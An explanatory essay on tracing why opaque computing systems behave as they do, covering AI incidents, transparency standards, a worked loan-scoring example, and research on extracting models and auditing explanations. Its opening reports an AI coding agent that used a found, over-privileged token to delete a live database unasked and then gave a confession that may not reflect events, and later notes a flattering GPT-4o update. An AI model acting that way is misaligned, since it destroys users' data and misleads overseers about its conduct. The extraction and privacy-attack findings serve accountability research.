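# Tracing why a computing system behaved as it did when its workings are secret

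## What it means to trace a system's behaviour to its causes

Traceability is the ability to establish afterwards what caused a computing system to behave in a particular way. The system may be a credit-scoring formula that fits on one line, an ordinary program, or a large AI model that operates other software. The provider is the company that builds the system or offers it as a service, and usually keeps part of it secret: the code, the numerical weights a model learned in training, the instructions it runs under, or the logs of what it did. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on people, such as a bank using a credit score, and may know little more than those people do. The affected person, about whom the system makes a decision, often sees only that decision.

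A malfunction in the spring of 2026 illustrates what tracing involves. On 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent took nine seconds to wipe the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software. This one was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It had been working in a test copy of the company's software when it hit a problem with its login credentials. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked it to explain what had happened. The reply read like a confession. The agent wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying," and said it had run a destructive command without being asked.

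Live Science points out that a language model generates text like this confession from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, and that the apologetic tone may only have been what an angry customer seemed to want. The confession is therefore not a record of what happened. Part of it is easy to check, because Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, received the deletion command. But Railway's data could not show whether the agent "guessed".

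Railway's account added causes that the confession left out. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that the agent had found an access token, a string of characters that works as a key, on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account because Railway's set-up pages did not make the narrower options obvious. Railway's programming interface then deleted the data at once, although customers who deleted data through the website had 48 hours to undo it. Crane had reported that the backups were gone too. According to Abdelwahab, they had only disappeared from view, which Crane could not tell from outside, and Railway recovered the data.

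### Where a cause can lie

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) takes from accident investigation the idea that an incident has a chain of causes, from organisational practice to the final error. When a system's workings are secret, it helps to sort these causes by location, because different parties hold the evidence for each. A cause may lie in the input, hidden instructions and settings, the model version, its training, the surrounding software, or human choices.

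The input is whatever the system received in a given case, such as an applicant's figures, a user's request or a web page that an agent opened. The affected person may know only part of it. Hidden instructions include the system prompt, a text that the provider places before every conversation. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt, which users could not have discovered by examining their own questions.

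Versions matter because providers update models without changing the product name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it flatter people, so anyone who repeated an old question after that date was asking a different system. The cause of the flattery lay in training, and Ezell and colleagues note that it was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

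OpenAI had more success explaining why its models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Its *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Finding such a concentration requires counts across a great many conversations, which a single user can't make because she has only her own.

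The software that passes text between a model and its tools can fail while the model works normally. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that gives generic advice because a limit on requests has blocked its access to the customer's order history. Human choices can also be causes. Someone at PocketOS gave an agent freedom to act, and someone at Railway designed the pages that produced a token with unrestricted permissions. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) therefore want investigators to have technical records and also organisational ones that cover design changes after release, documented safeguards and who approved what.

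Often several of these causes are each necessary. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into leaking private data, the leak depends on both the page and the software's failure to filter it. People tend to call the one they can change "the cause".

### Record, explanation, verification

Someone who asks "why did it do that?" may want to know what happened, why it happened, or whether the account she has received is true. A record answers the question of what happened. It contains the inputs, the output, the time and the version in use. An explanation connects these to causes. Driverless cars have supplied examples of a record without an explanation: according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, companies often shared data from their cars' event recorders with investigators, and the data showed what had gone wrong but not why. (IEEE is an international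 association of engineers that also writes technical standards.)

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, makes a similar division into "what happened", "how" the system reached a decision, and "why", including what the decision means to the user. It has no separate place for verification, meaning a check of whether the account is true. A provider can give a fluent explanation that is wrong, and the wording of an explanation does not guarantee that it is faithful, that is, that it reports the factors that produced the output. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) recall in *IEEE P7001* that this problem troubled the group drafting an IEEE standard on transparency. Some users need more than a log, but a system's explanation of itself is already an interpretation and can introduce its own errors.

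That standard is IEEE 7001, which IEEE (2022) published in March 2022 and still lists as active. Its general principle, according to the abstract, is that it "should always be possible to understand why and how" a system behaved as it did. The 2021 draft defined transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to "the causes of some action, decision or behavior", and presented in a form and at a level of detail meaningful to the recipient.

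Because the definition includes the recipient, the draft sets separate requirements for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the maximum achievable). Winfield and colleagues abbreviate two of the scales, for robots only, as follows.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
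|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
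| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The lower levels give investigators a record, and only level 4, which requires access to the robot's internal processes, gives them something like an explanation. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a decent manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues themselves call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want the level reported for each group.

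There is also a gap for people about whom a system makes decisions. The abstract mentions someone denied a loan because of a faulty credit score, but on the plainest reading the user of a credit score is the bank. The applicant would then belong with the general public, whose levels begin with the system identifying itself as a machine and go on to warnings and information about the data it collects, but don't include the "why" function.

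As Winfield and colleagues summarise them, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, treat transparency as a combination of traceability, explainability and communication. Explainability means explaining a system and its decisions in a way that suits the person concerned, and communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. This division usefully separates the trail of evidence from the explanation. Unlike the IEEE definition, it does not mention honesty, though neither scheme by itself gives the recipient a way to check for it.

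### A refused loan

Suppose that a bank uses the following rule, with income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars, and lends to anyone who scores 5 or more:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + years at address

An applicant has an income of 2, a debt of 1 and 3 years at her address. Her score is 4 − 3 + 3 = 4, and the bank refuses her.

What the applicant can find out depends first on her access. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and see outputs, while full access means being able to inspect weights, code, configuration, training data and logs. There are many levels in between. Ezell and colleagues, for instance, recommend that companies keep certain logs and documents and give them to incident investigators on request. The applicant starts with less than black-box access, because the only honest input she can send is her own and the bank may not show her the score.

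A record of her case would contain her three figures, the score, the threshold, the date and the version of the rule. She could use it to catch a wrong input. If she earns 3 but a clerk typed 2, her correct score is 6 and the bank should give her a different answer. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives this as one reason for telling people what data went into a decision.

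A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each input a number for its share in the output. These numbers depend on the starting point used for comparison. Counting from zero, her income contributed +4, her debt −3 and her years at the address +3, so only debt lowered her score. Another applicant just succeeds with income 3, debt 1 and 2 years at the address, for a score of 5. Compared with him, her income contributed −2, her debt 0 and her years +1, which adds up to the one point she is short. In this comparison, only income lowered her score, and debt made no difference. Both attributions are correct arithmetic on the same rule, but a letter that gives "debt" as the main reason conceals the choice of starting point.

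A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. The applicant needs one more point, which she could get with an income of 2.5, a debt of two-thirds, or a fourth year at the same address. This is probably the most useful explanation for someone who just wants the loan, particularly the option of not moving for another year, but the bank chooses which of these changes to mention.

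All three take the rule as given, without explaining why debt counts three times over. A statistical model may have learned the weight from past repayments, and a manager may have picked the threshold. At a threshold of 4, she would have had her loan. The ICO distinguishes outcome-based explanations, which cover a particular decision, from process-based ones, which cover how an organisation designed and governs the system. Questions about the weight and the threshold mostly concern the process, and an organisation can describe its process at length without identifying the cause of any one refusal.

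She also cannot tell whether the bank's account is true. The software might turn down everyone in her district before it computes a score, then fill in the letter from the formula, and her letter would look exactly the same. She could test the account by waiting a year and applying again with a score of 5, but the test would work only if the bank had not changed the rule in the meantime. An inspector with full access could settle the question in an afternoon.

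### Why providers withhold the causes

The most familiar reason for secrecy is commercial. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, part of an intergovernmental set of AI principles, says that transparency does not generally extend to disclosing source code or proprietary datasets. It adds that such material may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome. That is fair for most applicants and most large models, but much less so for an expert acting for the applicant, and it is false for a formula with three terms.

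Security is another reason to keep a system's workings secret, and Winfield and colleagues concede that a lack of transparency is often the first line of defence. Publishing what a fraud filter looks for would show people how to get past it.

Gaming by users is harder to judge because it is so close to something desirable. The ICO says one purpose of explanation is to let people change their behaviour and get a better result next time. The applicant becomes a safer borrower by paying off some of her debt, and everyone gains. But if she moves the debt into her brother's name for the week of the application, her score rises by just as much and the bank's risk does not change. The same explanation helps her do either, so a lender's objection is strongest where an input is easy to fake.

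Some of the secret information belongs to other people. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging what users do, which investigators need, raises privacy concerns. Ezell and colleagues observe that public incident databases, which rely on voluntary reports, usually lack an agent's reasoning trace, the text a language model writes while working towards its answer. Privacy is a good reason to keep one customer's data from another, but not to keep the applicant's own three figures from her.

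Finally, an explanation can help someone copy the system. NIST lists the extraction of models and training data through the interface a system offers its users among common security concerns, and the loan rule shows how explanations can also reveal a model. Suppose the bank sends the applicant the attribution counted from zero, which is +4, −3 and +3. She knows her own figures, so she divides by 2, 1 and 3 and gets the bank's weights, 2, −3 and 1. If the bank also tells her that one more year at her address would have been just enough, she can work out the threshold. She must also guess that the bank merely adds up weighted figures, but if she is right, she has learned the whole rule from one refusal and two truthful explanations.

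## What mathematics says about explanations from a hidden system

A counterfactual explanation can reveal the loan rule just as an attribution does. Suppose the bank keeps all scores secret and tells the refused applicant only that 0.5 more income, a third less debt, or one more year at her address would have been just enough. Each change closes the same gap between her score and the threshold. If she calls that gap one point and divides it by each change, she gets weights of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 for income, 1 ÷ (−1/3) = −3 for debt and 1 ÷ 1 = 1 for years. An application with an income of 2.5, a debt of 1 and 3 years at the address would just have succeeded. These weights give it a score of 5, so the threshold is 5.

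She has guessed the size of the gap, but a wrong guess changes only the scale of the rule. With a gap of ten points, she would get weights of 20, −30 and 10 and a threshold of 50, and the bank would accept and refuse exactly the same people under that rule. One complete answer therefore reveals everything about the rule except its scale. If the bank had mentioned only the extra year, she would have learned nothing about how it weighs income against debt.

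Researchers have worked out how far this kind of leak extends to other rules and whether the applicant could tell that the bank's answer was true. Their results are theorems, so they hold without exception when their assumptions are met, but their relevance to a real provider depends largely on how well those assumptions fit it.

### Rebuilding a rule from its explanations

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues studied explanations that consist of a gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each input rises slightly. Many tools that highlight the important parts of an image start from gradients. For a linear rule like the bank's, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single query reveals them.

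They also solved a harder case, a small neural network with two layers. Such a network computes several weighted sums of its inputs, replaces any negative sum with zero, and adds up the results using another set of weights. It therefore follows different linear rules in different regions, with a border wherever one of the sums passes zero. If the bank deducts 3 points per unit of debt up to a debt of 2, and 5 points per unit beyond that, the gradient for debt is −3 below the border and −5 above it. The jump of −2 is the contribution of one hidden unit. The attack follows a random line through the space of possible inputs, finds each jump by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and records the jump's size. The attacker can't tell from the jumps on which side of its border each unit is active, but can work this out by solving a set of linear equations.

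Copying a two-layer network with h hidden units from its gradients takes on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of inputs. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of d × h queries, where d is the number of inputs. For 100 units and 1,000 inputs, ignoring constant factors, the attacker needs several hundred queries with gradients and at least 100,000 with outputs alone. But the gradient method requires exact gradients at any input the attacker chooses, including absurd ones. It also requires that no hidden unit's weights be a combination of the other units' weights, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. Milli and colleagues left three-layer networks as an open question. *SoK* (2026) surveys measured attacks on deeper networks, which produce approximate copies.

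Most theorems about counterfactuals use a stricter definition than the bank's letter did: a counterfactual is the closest input that gets a different decision. For linear rules, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, found that the choice of distance measure has a large effect on how much a counterfactual reveals about the rule. With ordinary straight-line distance, one counterfactual is enough to reveal the rule, because the shortest way to a flat boundary runs at right angles to it, in the direction given by the rule's weights. The closest successful version of the refused applicant has about $1,430 more income, $2,140 less debt and 26 more days at her address. In the rule's own units, these changes are in the ratio 2 : −3 : 1.

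A bank could instead measure distance by adding up the size of each change. The closest version then differs only in debt, which has the largest weight, and the applicant learns much less. Otto and colleagues prove that p + 1 answers, where p is the number of inputs, are enough for distances of this kind, so she would need at most four. Their results also cover logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability.

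### Where nonlinear models resist

A curved boundary has no single direction, but each closest counterfactual still reveals a flat surface that touches the boundary at one point. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) calculated how well n such surfaces approximate the whole boundary. If the accepted region is smooth and bulges outwards everywhere, the share of wrongly predicted cases shrinks like n^(−2/(d−1)), where d is the number of inputs. With three inputs, doubling the number of counterfactuals halves the error, but with 24 inputs, halving it takes nearly 2,900 times as many. That rate is for randomly chosen queries, and the error fell faster in their simulations.

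For neural networks, whose boundaries can bend either way, the analysis divides the input space into small cells. The attacker succeeds if she collects at least one counterfactual in every cell that the boundary crosses. After n queries, the probability of this is at least 1 − k(1 − v)^n, where k is the number of cells the boundary crosses and v is the share of queries that lead to the cell that is hardest to hit. If k is 1,000 and v is one in a thousand, about 11,500 queries give her at least a 99 percent chance. A more convoluted boundary raises k and lowers v.

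Banks usually explain refusals but not approvals. Dissanayake and Dutta show that this does little to keep a linear rule secret. An attacker sending random applications needs only one refusal, and if half of all possible applications fail, seven attempts give her a better than 99 percent chance of getting the rule.

Decision trees, which sort cases by a series of cut-off values, can be hard to copy for a different reason. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives an algorithm that requests the counterfactual of a central point, uses the answer to find a cut-off, divides the space there and repeats the process in each part. This produces an exact copy of the tree's decisions, and it also works for large collections of trees. In the worst case, a tree with n cut-offs spread over p inputs takes on the order of (n/p)^p queries, because the decisions may alternate like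 the squares of a chessboard and the attacker has to query every region. Twenty cut-offs on two inputs make about 100 regions, while fifty on ten inputs make almost ten million. The attacker must also be able to ask for the closest counterfactual within ranges of input values that she chooses, which no loan applicant can do.

The provider may be unable to supply exact counterfactuals. According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), finding the closest counterfactual is computationally hard for combinations of models and for most single models, though not for decision trees. Theorems that assume exact answers therefore fit simple models best. An attacker who wants only a good imitation doesn't need exact counterfactuals, since Dissanayake and Dutta's practical method requires only that they lie reasonably near the boundary. Nonlinearity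 therefore protects much better against recovery of the exact rule than against a usable copy.

### The bouncer problem

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a remote provider to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but gives them a different reason. They divide the inputs into those the provider will admit to using and those it wants to hide, and ask whether the person turned away can detect the lie.

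The bank in the earlier example secretly refuses everyone from one district. A man who lives there has an income of 3, a debt of 1 and 2 years at his address, so the official formula gives him 5 points, enough to be accepted. The bank invents another formula in which debt counts 3.5 instead of 3, which lowers his score to 4.5. It can then send him a letter, correctly derived from the invented formula, giving his debt as the reason for the refusal. If he checks the letter, he will find that his figures are right and that they lead to a refusal under that formula.

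Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such an invention is always possible. Every rule that uses only admissible inputs has an opposite, which accepts everyone the rule refuses and refuses everyone it accepts. Exactly one rule in each pair refuses this man, so half of all admissible rules fit his case, and he cannot tell from a single explanation whether the bank really uses one of them. The proof assumes in his favor that the bank always gives a complete explanation that agrees with his data and with the decision, although real providers can be vaguer.

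A rejected loan applicant can show that the bank secretly used his address by finding someone with the same income, debt and years who lives elsewhere and got the loan. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an "incoherent pair" if they match on every admissible input but get different decisions. Such a pair exists only if the rule uses a hidden input, and any rule that does so produces at least one. In the worst case there is just one pair, and finding it for certain requires trying every possible input, so a partial search that finds none doesn't prove that the bank is honest.

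### Pooling the answers

The typical case is very different from the worst case. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers with 24 features each. The four features to hide were employment, age, being a foreigner, and sex and marital status combined. When they gave customers another person's values for all four, the decision changed in 4.25 percent of cases. Swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27 percent. They calculate from these rates that a tester needs 160 pairs to detect the use of all four features with 99 percent confidence, and 2,555 pairs for sex and marital status alone. Those figures are actually for 99.9 percent confidence, and 99 percent requires only about 110 and 1,700 pairs. A consumer organisation could run that many tests, unless the provider blocks people who send too many queries.

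The organisation would have to make up applications, because real customers rarely match on everything except the hidden feature. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider a group that has only randomly drawn real cases, with the decision and explanation for each. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should hold in a region around the person, such as "we refuse applicants with more than 1 unit of debt and less than 4 years at their address". The group can look for other members in that region and count how often the rule gets their decisions wrong.

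The difficulty is finding other members of the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the locality of a set of explanations as the share of the population that falls into the smallest region, and prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to one divided by that share. If the smallest region covers one customer in a thousand, the auditor needs thousands of cases. No auditing method avoids this requirement. For each method, they construct a model and a set of explanations that mislead it at least a third of the time when it has too few cases, because regions with only a handful of members look the same whether the explanations are good or bad. They also give a method that works once there are enough cases, which sets some of the data aside and uses the rest to test the explanations.

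The region an explanation covers can be extremely small. In one example, the population lies on three nested spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different decision from the other two. A linear rule offered as an explanation is then either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With three inputs, that is a ninth of the population. With 24, it is about one person in 94 billion, which is more people than have ever applied for a loan. The example is artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect similar results for images. They conclude that in such cases groups of users can never audit explanations, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

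Their pessimism does not extend to a credit score with a few inputs. A method called Anchors searches for a few conditions under which the decision almost never changes, and it makes the region covered by those conditions as large as it can. The researchers accept that outsiders can audit Anchors on small tables of data. The theorems also do not cover SHAP, a popular attribution method, because its numbers do not refer to any definite region.

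People can also pool the decisions they receive to reconstruct a hidden rule. Otto and colleagues show that each decision eliminates some combinations of weights, and that with enough decisions anyone can compute what a linear rule will do with certain new applicants without asking. Dissanayake and Dutta point out that applying for credit can lower a person's credit score, so people might want to work out their chances from other people's decisions before they apply.

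### True explanations that settle too little

An honest provider can also give an explanation that misleads. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which compare a case with a starting point called the baseline. Their theorem covers every method with two properties. First, the numbers the method assigns to the inputs, called attributions, must add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the baseline. Second, if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, an input's attribution must depend only on that input's own function.

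Two models that score people on debt alone can give the same attribution but respond differently to a small repayment. The first model gives 7 points for no debt and deducts 3 per unit, so someone with a debt of 1 gets 4. The second also gives 7 points for no debt, but its score falls to 3 at a debt of 0.5 and then rises to 4 at a debt of 1. Compared with a baseline of no debt, the attribution for this person is 4 − 7 = −3 in both models. A small repayment would raise the score under the first model and lower it under the second.

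The general proof uses the same trick of keeping the model unchanged near the applicant and altering it further away until the attribution takes any chosen value. Two models that behave in opposite ways near her can then have identical attributions. So no test based on the attribution alone can be guaranteed to do better than guessing at whether raising an input would help her, or whether that input matters at all.

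The theorem requires a model that can bend, as neural networks can. The bank's linear rule cannot, so its attributions counted from zero correctly show whether each input raises or lowers the result. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable for a typical trained network. But for one very simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the sign of the attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. A plain gradient reliably shows the effect of tiny changes, but Milli and colleagues could quickly rebuild a model from such gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend querying the model many times around the case in question, which an applicant without black-box access cannot do.

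Correlated inputs make it hard to rank inputs by importance, even in simple models. If a bank stores both annual income and monthly pay, one model can put all its weight on the first and another all its weight on the second, and they will make the same predictions. A ranking must then change from one model to the other, misdescribe one of them, or leave the two inputs unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a proof checked in the programming language Lean, that no ranking is stable, faithful and complete under such correlation. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related failure for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and shows that giving the whole group one number can avoid it.

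A refused loan applicant may care less about the model than about whether the refusal was a mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that the 2017 proposal that made counterfactuals popular also recommended them for contesting decisions. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) shows that they give little help with this. It treats a refusal as wrong if the bank, using its own threshold, would have approved the loan had it known the true chance that someone with the applicant's features would repay.

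Suppose a rejected loan applicant learns that a nearly identical applicant would have been approved, and everyone agrees that the two deserve the same decision. One decision must be wrong, but it may be the other applicant's approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for Anchors and for LIME, a method that fits a simple linear rule to the model's outputs near a case. If LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan improves her chances, the model's probabilities are probably wrong for some similar applications, though the errors may not affect any decisions. Most models are wrong in some cases, so this is a weak argument for reversing her rejection.

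They identify other evidence that would be strong enough. The applicant could show that the bank used a wrong figure or ignored a decisive fact, just as a student accused of cheating could produce her earlier drafts. Disagreement about her among equally good models would also count. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting values, and 30 of them would approve her. Then 70 are wrong if approval is correct and 30 are wrong if refusal is correct, so a model picked at random from this procedure has at least about a 30 percent chance of getting her case wrong. This assumes that her data are right and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it picked. Such disagreement is a much better ground for complaint than a counterfactual, but only the bank can train the other 99 models.

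### Coarser answers

A provider worried about copying might give less exact answers. If the bank rounds amounts of money up to the next $5,000 and periods up to full years, it will write to the refused applicant that she needs 0.5 more income, 0.5 less debt or one more year. Dividing as before, she gets weights of 2, −2 and 1, but the weight for debt is wrong. She can conclude only that, relative to the gap, income counts for at least 2, debt for at least 2 in the other direction and years for at least 1.

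Other people's letters narrow this down, and rounding does not stop a patient attacker who can choose her queries. Otto and colleagues cite an older result that even yes-or-no decisions reveal a linear rule to any desired precision, and that the number of queries needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision. They also studied counterfactuals with a safety margin, under which the applicant still succeeds if her figures shift a little. With these, the attacker needs at most twice as many queries, because she must request one ordinary decision in addition to each explanation.

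Vague explanations are harder to check. "Your debt is too high" fits every invented formula in which debt counts against the applicant, so a dishonest bank can more easily avoid being caught. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows that even truthful conditions of the kind Anchors produces can be useless in the worst case, because the region they describe may stretch away from the decision boundary and add nothing to what the refusal already showed. Typical conditions did help in the paper's experiments. A claim can be broad without being vague. "We refuse everyone with a debt above 3" covers many customers, so a few of them could catch a lie by comparing letters. By Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's theorem, this breadth is what makes the claim possible to audit.

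### A provider bound to one model

The bouncer's trick depends on inventing a new rule for each person. If the bank had to derive every explanation from one fixed model, it could not count debt at 3.5 for the man in the excluded district and at 3 for everyone else. Yadav and colleagues study a truthful provider with one fixed model and an auditor who wants to know whether a certain feature can affect the decision. For a linear rule, the auditor needs only one counterfactual, the closest input that gets a different decision. If the feature has the same value in both inputs, it has no weight. For a decision tree whose explanations show the path each case took, the number of queries she needs grows at most in proportion to the number of branching points. Without explanations, she would have to test about 460 random pairs to have a 99 percent chance of detecting a feature that matters in one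 pair out of a hundred.

A commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a model's weights without revealing them, could in principle hold a provider to one model. The auditor would still need assurance that the decisions and the explanations both come from that model. Some obstacles would remain even then, because Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's analysis of auditing and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem on honest attributions already concern a single fixed model. With correlated inputs, even a ranking that is faithful to the fixed model may reverse when the bank next retrains.

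A truthful counterfactual for the bank's own rule would let an auditor check in one query whether the district matters. It would also reveal the rule, because the changes it lists are proportional to the weights.

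## Experiments on how much explanations reveal to rivals and attackers

The bank's rule has three inputs, and truthful answers reveal it almost immediately. Most commercial models are larger and most explanations less exact, so researchers have tested what an attacker can learn from them in practice. Many of the tests concern model extraction, the building of a working copy of a hidden model from its answers or explanations. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of new cases in which the copy gives the same answer as the original.

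An attacker can copy a model from its decisions alone, so a fidelity of 90 percent doesn't by itself show how much the explanations helped. *SoK*, which reviews 25 attack studies, therefore measures the leak from an explanation by comparing the same attack with and without it. Many of the studies also improved other parts of the attack, so their headline figures are hard to interpret.

### Copying a classifier

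Gradients help attackers the most. According to *SoK*, Milli and colleagues' copy of a small image network reached 95 percent accuracy on handwritten digits after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 with plain labels. On two larger networks, gradients cut the number of queries roughly tenfold. A later attack called MEGEX needed 2.5 million queries instead of 20 million to reach 81 percent accuracy on small colour photographs. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that needing fewer queries matters when a provider charges for each one. Banks do not send applicants gradients, so the results for counterfactuals and attributions are more relevant to them.

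*SoK* reports that in 2020 Aïvodji and colleagues used 1,000 queries with counterfactuals to copy a model that predicts incomes from US census data, with a fidelity of about 93 percent. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked five kinds of model trained on the same census data, also with up to 1,000 queries. Their most basic attack used no explanations and still reached 81 to 88 percent for four of the five. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in other ways, but the 2020 attack would probably have achieved most of its fidelity without the counterfactuals.

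Counterfactuals help attackers much more when the model is a decision tree. On credit, income and criminal-justice data, Khouna and colleagues' tree-copying algorithm produced exact copies with orders of magnitude fewer queries than an older exact method, which uses no counterfactuals but requires knowing which branch each case ends in. They also tested two older attacks that train only approximate copies. These did better with rough counterfactuals than with the closest ones, apparently because the rough ones were more varied. A provider that can't compute the closest counterfactuals is therefore not necessarily safer.

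Attributions revealed surprisingly little. An earlier attack, Autolycus, used SHAP and LIME rankings to decide which inputs to vary next. Magara and colleagues replaced the ranking with a random choice and changed nothing else. Compared with random choice, the SHAP ranking changed average fidelity by −0.16 percentage points and the LIME ranking by −0.64 over 30 combinations of dataset and model, so neither gave an overall advantage. The ranking helped with some models, by up to 9.8 points, and hurt with others.

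LIME also reports ranges, such as "income between $30,000 and $45,000", and these did help the attacker, raising fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by 41 points in the best case, a model that recommends crops. But LIME's default ranges are the quartiles of a set of background data and do not depend on the model, so an attacker with a few similar records can compute nearly the same ranges without the service. In the 12 combinations where LIME's ranges clearly helped, the attacker's own ranges worked at least as well on average, and for some crop models one example per crop was enough. The service's ranges were clearly better, by 5.4 points, only when the attacker had examples of about a third of the categories.

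These attackers had advantages that a real one may lack. Magara and colleagues assumed that the attacker has some records of the right kind, sees the model's probabilities as well as its decisions, and knows which type of model to train. A business customer of a scoring service is a more plausible attacker than a loan applicant, because the customer could send in 1,000 applications. Even with a copy of the current model, that customer would lack the repayment records that the lender will use to train the next one. The experiments show how difficult copying is technically, but none measured whether a rival with a copy won any customers.

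### Whose data an explanation exposes

An explanation can also expose private information about the people whose data trained the model. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they have the disease.

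The distance between a record and its counterfactual can reveal whether the record was in the training data, because models often respond slightly differently to cases they trained on than to new ones. *SoK* reports a test of this attack by Pawelczyk and colleagues on data about home-equity loans. When the attacker wrongly flagged 1 of every 100 records outside the training data, the attack correctly identified about 5 of every 100 records in it, compared with 1 by guessing. On several versions of two other datasets, the attack did hardly better than chance. *Explanations Leak* (2026) found a larger effect on recordings of brain activity, where counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58 to 77 percent.

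These attackers could query the model, but *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and Lautraite, 2026) showed that an attack can succeed with only a collection of counterfactuals. Applicants who pool their letters to check on a bank might therefore expose other customers if they publish the collection.

The highest figures come from *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 explanation methods on three sets of pictures. The attack was allowed to mistake only one in 1,000 outside pictures for one of the model's training pictures. With SHAP it identified between 5 and 29 percent of the training pictures, depending on the set, and with Anchors between 43 and 81 percent. However, when the researchers prepared the attack in the standard way, it found at most about half a percent on the one set for which they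 report this. It became strong after they trained it with outside pictures from a different source than the model's training pictures, so some of its success may reflect differences between the sources. They also ran each attack with 20 random starting points and kept the best result, which suits a worst-case audit but overstates the typical risk.

Explanations can also reveal private information about people who were never in the training data. The refused applicant's attribution, counted from zero, was +4 for income, −3 for debt and +3 for years. Anyone who knows the bank's weights and finds her letter can divide these by 2, −3 and 1 to get her income, debt and time at the address. *SoK* describes experiments in which Luo and colleagues similarly recovered customers' private inputs from SHAP-style reports, using services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Their attack was only approximate,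 but Toma and Kikuchi recovered the inputs without error for linear regression with exact values. The remedy is ordinary care with letters and stored reports, which leaves the applicant's explanation intact.

### A security fix that removed a measuring tool

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000. Until early 2024, OpenAI's programming interface showed customers the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let them apply a "logit bias", which makes chosen tokens more or less likely. By combining the two over many queries, a customer could work out the probabilities of all the other tokens.

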